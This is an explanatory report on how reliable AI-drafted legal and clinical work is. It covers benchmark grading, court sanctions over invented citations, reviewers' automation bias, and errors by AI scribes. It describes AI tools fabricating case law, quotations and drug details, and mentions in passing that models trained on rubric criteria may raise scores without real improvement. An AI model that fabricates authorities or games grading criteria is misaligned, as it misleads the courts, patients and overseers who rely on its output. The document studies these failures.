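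Harvey's first published scores provide some evidence about whether self-checking helps. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) compared what agents did with how they scored in May, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. Agents that reviewed a draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that drafted without any review scored 1.2 points lower. Agents that returned to the source documents after drafting scored only 0.3 points higher. These are correlations, and Opus 4.7 revised its work more than the other models did, so part of the advantage may come from the better model rather than the revision.

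### Whether all-pass grading is too strict

Some criteria cover errors much less serious than overlooking a contract. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies how models write rubrics, quotes the criterion "Executive Summary includes total contract value of $43.2 million" from a LAB task with 73 criteria. A memo that gives the right figure only on its third page could fail that criterion, and therefore the whole task, even though a partner would need only a minute to move the number. Artificial Analysis also treats a document as missing if its filename is slightly wrong, which a partner would not do.

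All-pass grading also magnifies errors in the test and in the judging. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks for the current version. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) were previously impossible to pass. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of satisfied criteria, with independent errors, would reject about 45% of perfect drafts graded on 60 criteria. Progress near a 100% pass rate may therefore be impossible to measure.

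A lenient measure, by contrast, can overstate how well a model performs. Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's older test of shorter legal tasks, and 2.5% on LAB. The two tests differ in both tasks and grading, but a vendor could truthfully advertise either score. Artificial Analysis offers an intermediate measure, a near-pass rate that allows one or two missed criteria. This rate is probably more useful to a firm whose lawyers revise every draft, provided that someone checks which criteria the drafts miss. That check matters because a missing severity rating is much easier to add than a missing contract.

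Neither leaderboard includes a score for lawyers, so it is hard to judge how bad 20.8% is. An experienced associate working from the same fifty-word instruction would surely miss some of the 57 Crestview criteria. The best agents would be close to associates who passed 30% of tasks, but far behind associates who passed 90%. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes a precedent for such a comparison, a Vals AI study that tested five legal products against a control group of lawyers on seven kinds of task.

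Thomson Reuters, a competitor of Harvey, has a partial comparison with human work from its own drafting benchmark, CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. They judged its response stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This suggests that a lawyer's draft is not a perfect standard either, although Thomson Reuters tested its own product and 50 tasks leave a wide margin of error.

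### What the source check leaves out

Artificial Analysis excludes citations to cases, statutes and legal doctrine from its hallucination check. In the bankruptcy paragraph from the first section, the check should catch the creditors' meeting date, because the court's notice contradicts it. It would miss the invented *Ostrander-Pell*, the misstated holding of *Kontrick* and the false rule on extensions. The rubric would catch these errors only if its criteria covered them. A rate of 0.03 per task therefore does not show how often a model invents or misuses legal authority. Scores on legal research questions come closer to measuring that.

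Alexander considers misgrounded citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases. CoCoBench checks for both, and distinguishes claims that the cited passage partly supports from claims that a different authority supports. A firm could combine the two approaches by checking drafts against the client's documents and, separately, against the law.

The check may also favour one developer. Artificial Analysis chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the checker, and OpenAI's models have the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard. Among the top 15 entries, their rates are 0.09 or less, while those of all other models are at least 0.36. Related models miss some of the same errors, so the checker might overlook more errors in OpenAI's drafts. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one, and found minimal self-preference in the panel that grades the criteria. Bias alone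 is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but a rerun with another company's checker would show how much of the gap remains, which matters to anyone relying on the 0.03 rate.

The judges' instructions also favour dismissing doubtful flags. That suits a rule that disqualifies a whole draft, but it probably makes the published number of hallucinations too low.

### Who designs the tests

Harvey sells legal agents and also decided what counts as good legal work in LAB. LawNext, a legal technology news site, thinks this is worth remembering but does not see it as a reason to call the benchmark unreliable. Harvey has published most of the tasks, so anyone can inspect their rubrics. Harvey also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models LAB ranks, among the benchmark's contributors.

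Each company's test favours its own products. One supplies a closed set of documents with every task, which suits software for reviewing contracts. The other, CoCoBench, comes from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Alexander's main example from it is an antitrust complaint supplied with no other documents, so the agent has to research the law. Both kinds of work are common in law firms. Alexander also criticises scores based only on yes-or-no criteria, because a response can name the right legal standard but apply it badly.

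Grupen and colleagues intend developers to use the public criteria as reward signals, and Harvey reports significant gains from training its own models on tasks such as reviewing documents for an acquisition. A model trained this way may learn to put a total in every executive summary because rubrics often ask for one, which could improve its drafts or only raise its score. The private tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they come from the same company and follow the same format, so they can't fully show whether the drafts have improved. A firm can check this by having its own lawyers write rubrics for a few finished matters and grade the drafts without knowing which system produced them.

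## What courts require and what human reviewers catch

A lawyer who signs an AI-written draft and files it in court takes responsibility for it. The lawyer is the last person who can check it before the judge and the opposing side read it, and courts have punished lawyers who did not. There is much less evidence on how many errors lawyers catch when they do check.

### The duty to check

In US federal courts, the duty to check court papers comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law", or by a serious argument for changing the law, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock explained in June 2026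 that courts judge this inquiry objectively, as of when the paper was signed. A lawyer's honest belief that an invented case was real is therefore not a defence.

The duty rests on the signer partly because a court can discipline a lawyer but not software. The signer can also look up the cited cases before filing. Otherwise, the court and the opposing side have to spend time checking them, and invented opinions may be attributed to real judges. Judge Linda Kevins of New York raised both harms in a January ruling, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

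A falling error rate doesn't remove the duty, because a lawyer's signature certifies the specific document being filed. If a tool invents only one citation in 10,000, the lawyer who files that one has still cited a case without reading it. It doesn't help if the legal point is right. One of the lawyers in *Withers* stressed that her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited for them did not exist. Aycock gave her no credit for this, and quoted an Alabama court that had called such a match "a stroke of pure luck".

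Courts have not accepted that the words "reasonable under the circumstances" allow lawyers to check citations less when a tool is known to be good. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes *Farris*, a case in which the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in April 2026 that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

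The English High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which it decided together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on a client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if somebody else did it. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, which helps explain why better tools don't end the duty, since a supervising solicitor is responsible for an excellent trainee's work too.

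### Whether a reliable tool allows lighter checking

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, does allow lighter checking, at least outside court. It says that how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the AI tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using a tool to summarise a large number of long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. The opinion adds that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it.

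This is a real concession, but the opinion doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a sample size. A lawyer would need about 59 error-free summaries in a row to show that the error rate is below 5%, by the calculation in the section on abstention. The test is also weak evidence of how a later version of the tool would perform, or how the tool would handle other kinds of contracts.

The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the output, including the citations, and correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. That last requirement would cover the decision missing from the bankruptcy paragraph in the first section. The association's model rule on candour, however, requires lawyers to disclose adverse controlling authority only if they know about it. A lawyer whose tool never found the decision would not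 break that rule, though the lawyer might still have failed to do competent research.

Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in May 2026. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), filers must now verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement applies whatever tool found the authorities. This check would catch the invented *Ostrander-Pell* and probably the misdescribed *Kontrick*, but the rule doesn't require a search for cases the filing leaves out.

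Other courts have preferred to deal with offenders individually. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers throughout its region to certify their use of AI, but declined to adopt it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one sanctioned firm. It also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose its source.

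### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. The list had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin excludes mere allegations of hallucination, but makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, and describes this as a judgement call. Most entries involve invented citations, but false quotations and misdescribed cases also count. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list, which reached 100 in October 2026, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed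 ones (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill analysed the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. Among lawyers' entries with a payment of more than a dollar, the median was $3,000, including both fines and awards of legal fees.

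The database is also a poor guide to which tools are unreliable. Courts named the tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may be named most often simply because more lawyers use it. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found Grammarly, a proofreading program, among the tools, so a lawyer who never asks an AI to do research can still end up with an error.

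### Why the count is not an error rate

US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. The worldwide total for each quarter has since started to fall. It was 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Neither the rise nor the fall shows how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because the count depends on several other quantities:

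decisions counted = AI-assisted filings × share with errors × share noticed × share that a court discusses

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with a false authority | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of those that somebody notices | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those that a court discusses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
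| Decisions counted | 100 | 300 | 75 |

Between the first and second years, the error rate halves but the number of errors people notice triples. That number then falls by three-quarters in the third year, even though the error rate stays the same, because people notice a smaller share of the errors.

AI use in law firms is growing. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The errors are changing too. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to notice than invented cases.

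Reporting is also uneven. According to UNC Law Library's article, the public sees only the instances in which somebody was caught and the court reported it. Trackers' counts of these also differ. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the office that administers the federal courts (Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026)). That would improve the count of sanctions but still miss errors that nobody noticed.

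Decisions also lag behind filings. The lawyers in *Withers* filed their papers in late 2025, and the court sanctioned them in June 2026. Late additions to the database probably also make recent quarters look too low. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

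Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and considers hallucinations a smaller problem than the publicity suggests. The first claim is plausible, because if more lawyers are using AI and courts are finding fewer invented cases, inventions have probably become rarer per filing. The decline is much weaker evidence that misdescribed cases are less common, and it is no evidence about omissions.

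### How errors got past the lawyers

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had little experience with the technology. Three disputes from 2026 are more informative about human review, because somebody was supposed to check each document.

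Sullivan & Cromwell is a Wall Street firm that advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI (Above the Law's *Sullivan Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us* (2026)). In April it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings case that contained invented citations and misquoted authorities. The firm admitted that its standard review had missed them (Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*). Lawyers from an opposing firm found the errors, and the list of corrections ran to three pages (ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*). Sullivan & Cromwell then rechecked its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it attributed to AI (Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026)).

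***Withers v. City of Aberdeen.*** In this dispute over legal fees, both sides cited cases that did not exist, four in the city's papers and two in the plaintiff's. The out-of-state lawyers who drafted the papers had used AI without checking its output. Each side also had a local Mississippi lawyer whose electronic signature was on the papers but who had not checked the citations. One of them had not seen the papers before they were filed.

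The city's drafter was a partner in a firm that required lawyers to verify AI output, but she ignored the policy. In her first account, she said the research software was not built to cover Mississippi law. The plaintiff's drafter told Aycock in January that she had not known AI could invent cases. In March, she filed two more papers that cited invented authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

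Lawyers normally have good reason to look for mistakes in the other side's brief, but none of these four noticed any until the court asked. Aycock fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from the district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and disqualified them from the case, leaving both clients without counsel.

Judges differ on how severely to treat lawyers who sign filings they didn't draft. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority, but released one of them from further sanctions. A Delaware magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each but spared a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

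***Leiske v. Kidd.*** The third dispute involved misgrounding. A Delaware lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the other side pointed out false quotations and invented legal propositions in it. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that company fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with the company's. In her July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will noted that this idea is absent from *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. She also mentioned non-existent citations, but the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real, and Brinsa (2026) agrees in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

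It later came out, Brinsa reports, that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and taught its training sessions. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training. The policy had not, however, kept the errors out of the brief.

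| Filing | Intended check | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | The firm's standard review | Opposing lawyers |
| The city's papers in *Withers* | A firm policy and a second signature | The court |
| The plaintiff's paper in *Withers* | A second signature | The court |
| The brief in *Leiske* | A junior lawyer and a paralegal | Opposing lawyers |

We can't tell from these cases how often review works, because the database doesn't include briefs that lawyers corrected before filing. But the cases do show that a policy or a second signature is poor evidence that anyone read the cited cases. Warnings don't always help either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to repeat the mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

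### A trial of AI-assisted legal work

Experiments can include the work that people got right. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 127 upper-level law students. The students did six tasks of the kind firms give junior lawyers, such as analysing a complaint and writing a persuasive letter. They used OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources), or no AI.

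Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work overall. They also raised productivity, which takes quality and time into account, on five of the six tasks. The statistically significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% for o1-preview. Students using Vincent AI handed in roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those using o1-preview handed in more.

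The researchers graded the finished work, so the hallucinations they counted were ones that the students had either missed or added themselves. The trial therefore measures the errors left after checking, which are the ones a client or court would receive. It doesn't show what share of the tools' errors the students caught, because that would require knowing how many errors the tools had produced. The students may also have checked less carefully than a lawyer who could face sanctions, and both tools are now well out of date. Still, the comparison between the tools suggests that people don't reliably remove the extra errors of a less accurate one.

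### People checking language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers measure it by giving people a mixture of outputs already known to be right or wrong. The best such studies with language models come from medicine.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult correct advice from GPT-4o. The other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The training evidently did not prevent the bad advice from lowering scores, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show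 whether training reduced the effect.

Reviewing a draft is closer to what a supervising lawyer does. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 family doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. Only one doctor addressed all four, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because the patients were fictional. But the task resembles reviewing a legal memo in an important way, because most of what the doctors read was fine.

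Surveys suggest the same. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The effort was self-reported, and confidence in the AI may have been highest on easy tasks that needed little thought. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

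### Whether rarer errors make reviewers less careful

None of these studies varied how often the model was wrong, so they can't show whether people check less carefully as models improve. The evidence for that comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from tasks that involve no automation.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. People caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Consistent reliability seems to have led people to watch less closely. An AI product that usually works well could have the same effect, although reading a memo is very different from watching gauges.

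Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, tested how rarity affects detection. People looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Participants had no computer advice, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in a computer.

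The experiment closest to professional judgement is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications with a predictive AI system. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those who knew theirs was worse. Experience offers only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from about 82% to 46%.

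Less careful checking doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. In the image experiment, a thousand images would contain 500 tools at the high rate, of which people would miss 35. At the low rate there would be ten tools, of which people would miss three. The searchers did four times worse, but far fewer tools escaped them. In general:

errors that get through = errors in the draft × share that the reviewer misses

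If drafts contain a tenth as many errors, more errors can get through only if the reviewer's miss rate rises more than tenfold, which is impossible if the reviewer was already missing more than 10% of them. The family doctors, for example, missed so many errors that almost any improvement in the drafts would help their patients.

The danger is greater where checking is currently thorough. Suppose 2% of a tool's citations are invented, and a lawyer who looks up every case catches 99% of the invented ones. Then 0.02% of the citations in the filed briefs are invented. If a new version invents only 0.1% but the lawyer stops looking cases up, the share in filed briefs rises to 0.1%, five times what it was before. Citation checks are the most exposed to this problem because they are tedious and would almost never find anything.

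A firm can check whether this is happening by planting errors in drafts its lawyers review, much as it would test a machine verifier. It would then remove any the lawyers miss before the document leaves the office. Repeating the test after each upgrade of the tool would show whether the lawyers' catch rate is falling. The test would also give lawyers feedback on the errors they missed, and the service workers in the March 2026 paper apparently lacked such feedback. Planted errors would have to be rare, because lawyers who expect one in every draft will look harder than usual.

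## Evidence from medicine, accounting and consulting

The best current models seldom invent facts about the client's matter when they draft legal documents, but most of their drafts still omit something required. Several medical studies count hallucinations and omissions separately, so they are good evidence on whether this pattern extends beyond law. Most of them examine AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to sign.

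### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to produce 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, with 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript that the note left out. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

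| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The hallucination and omission rates have different denominators. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) quotes both as results from the same 13,000 sentences, which makes omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations, but the doctors marked nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. Some of these omissions are probably the same missing fact counted more than once, since people often take several sentences to say one thing.

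Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Removing every hallucination from these notes would still leave about three-quarters of the major errors.

The rates depended heavily on the prompt. Over one series of prompts, major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. When doctors wrote the notes themselves, they hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less. The model, GPT-4, is long out of date. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which uses such prompts in its product.

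The notes averaged 29 sentences, so at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counted whole documents and found that, of 100 summaries by GPT-4, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% omitted relevant information. The two studies' hallucination rates are therefore much closer than 1.47% and 42% suggest.

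### Scribes on the market

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a commercial AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Doctors graded 356 of their own draft notes and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. But slightly more notes had a hallucination that risked serious harm (nine) than an omission that did (seven). The doctors graded the notes from memory, usually about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of what the notes left out.

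*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on more recent products. Mostly in August 2026, the researchers ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the study. An AI model searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and models from two developers then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

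The surviving findings included 207 cases of wrong content, 181 of added content and 143 omissions. Wrong and added content are both hallucinations as defined here, so hallucinations outnumbered omissions by 388 to 143. These counts include duplicates, because separate searches often found the same error.

Some of the errors were dangerous. One note recorded half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified. Another replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

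Fabrication is still more common in these products than in the best legal drafts. The test was harsh in one respect, because the scribes had no patient record to take names and dates from. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The product versions were not disclosed, so the results can't show whether a newer model would do better.

The balance between hallucinations and omissions also depends on the reviewer. In earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23% here. Fox and colleagues had one model review 1,295 possible errors twice, and it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The strict standard probably undercounts omissions, because a reviewer can easily defend them as reasonable in a concise note. It also seems to undercount errors in general. Two clinicians who checked samples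 judged 32 of 33 confirmed errors to be genuine, but also all 13 rejected ones.

Some widely reported findings about scribes rest on much less evidence. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 vendors approved by Ontario had problems with accuracy or completeness. The tests used only two simulated consultations, and Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) relays a consultant's objection that they were several years old. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations during a hospital trial, but this figure doesn't measure the share of notes that contained them.

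### Finding what a note leaves out

A doctor can delete a false sentence when reading a clinical note, but has to remember the consultation to notice an omission. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* points out that relying on memory in this way brings back part of the work a scribe is supposed to save.

Judge models also have trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), judges scored pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would do so in 50% of pairs.

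Rewording the instructions did not help much. Detection improved more when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of them. It also wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Neither version could reliably detect that a finding was missing from one section if the note mentioned it under another heading.

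Doctors may not share this weakness. In an experiment with planted errors, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But doctors' own notes are not a reliable standard for grading. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one.

Checking a note against a transcript also can't correct errors in the transcript. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. Of these, 11 appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. A note can therefore match the interpreter's English and still misreport what the patient said.

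### What HealthBench Professional measures

HealthBench Professional, the clinicians' version of OpenAI's HealthBench, has 525 tasks in which a model answers a clinician's question. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for each task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 at launch, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

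The product scored 59 on a test in which OpenAI deliberately included many difficult conversations, and about a third of the tasks came from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses. The score does not mean that 41% of what the product wrote was false. OpenAI reports that in separate testing on everyday clinical work, doctors rated 99.6% of the product's responses safe and accurate.

*InclusionMed* (2026), an open evaluation project, ran newer models on the benchmark and sorted the criteria by what they assess. The table shows the share of criteria that models met, weighted by importance.

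| Model | Medical accuracy | Completeness | Gathering and clarifying information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.6% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 84.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.0% | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Median of ten leading models | 72.4% | 74.5% | 66.1% |

None of the project's eight categories measures fabrication separately. A model could fail an accuracy criterion about a drug dose by giving the wrong dose or by giving none. As in Legal Research Bench, a model also loses no points for a fabricated claim that no criterion covers. The benchmark does show that leading models often fail to ask for information they need. Seven of the ten had their lowest scores in that category.

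OpenAI has published more direct evidence that false statements are becoming rarer. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. It gives no starting rate, so the remaining rate is unknown. Physicians also judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and failed to ask for context less often than older models. If those results are right, omissions are falling too, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

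PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also ran, is the closest parallel to the legal drafts. An agent works through 100 cases in a simulated records system, and a case counts as successful only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the 670 checkpoints but completed only 62 cases. It usually found the right information, and most of its failures came in using it. It failed 3% of the checkpoints for retrieving data, 10% of those for clinical reasoning, 11% for carrying out actions and 13% for documentation.

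### Reconciling accounts

Accountants can catch many false figures mechanically because the same amount appears in several places. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction is recorded as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, and this year's opening balances should match last year's closing balances. In a tie-out, accountants check every figure in draft accounts against the records behind it. Once a person or a language model has matched the figures across documents, a program can do the arithmetic exactly.

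These checks don't detect a transaction that is missing from all the records. Suppose a company reports assets of £3 million, liabilities of £1 million and equity of £2 million, but never recorded an unpaid £500,000 bill for repairs. The correct figures are liabilities of £1.5 million and equity of £1.5 million, but the balance sheet balances either way. An auditor could find the bill only by looking beyond that year's records, for example at later payments.

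Legora tested GPT-6 Astra on a tie-out, and its agent found all four planted errors. The result comes from a vendor's case study that OpenAI published to promote the model. Artificial Lawyer describes only one of the errors, a gap in the revenue note, which is the kind a tie-out is designed to expose.

The agent also completed about 50 more checks than it had with the previous model, and still got right every check the previous model had got right. Legora reports an improvement of nearly 40% on this workflow, but only about 3% on average across its benchmark of legal tasks. This may be because models gain most where they can compare one figure with another, but it could also be because Legora and OpenAI chose which workflow to publicise.

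### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report, published in July 2025, found widespread problems, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, then alerted the media to false references in it. Fortune (2025) credits him with discovering them.

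The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations told Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for a response the same day. In further correspondence, it demanded a check of all references and citations, and a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the corrected report. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee, about US$290,000 (Newsday, 2025). Deloitte had used GPT-4o to help draft parts of the report, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte's AI fiasco*.

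The fabrications in Deloitte's report included three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. In the revised version, published in October, Deloitte removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. It also rewrote the reference list and corrected typing errors, which were not hallucinations.

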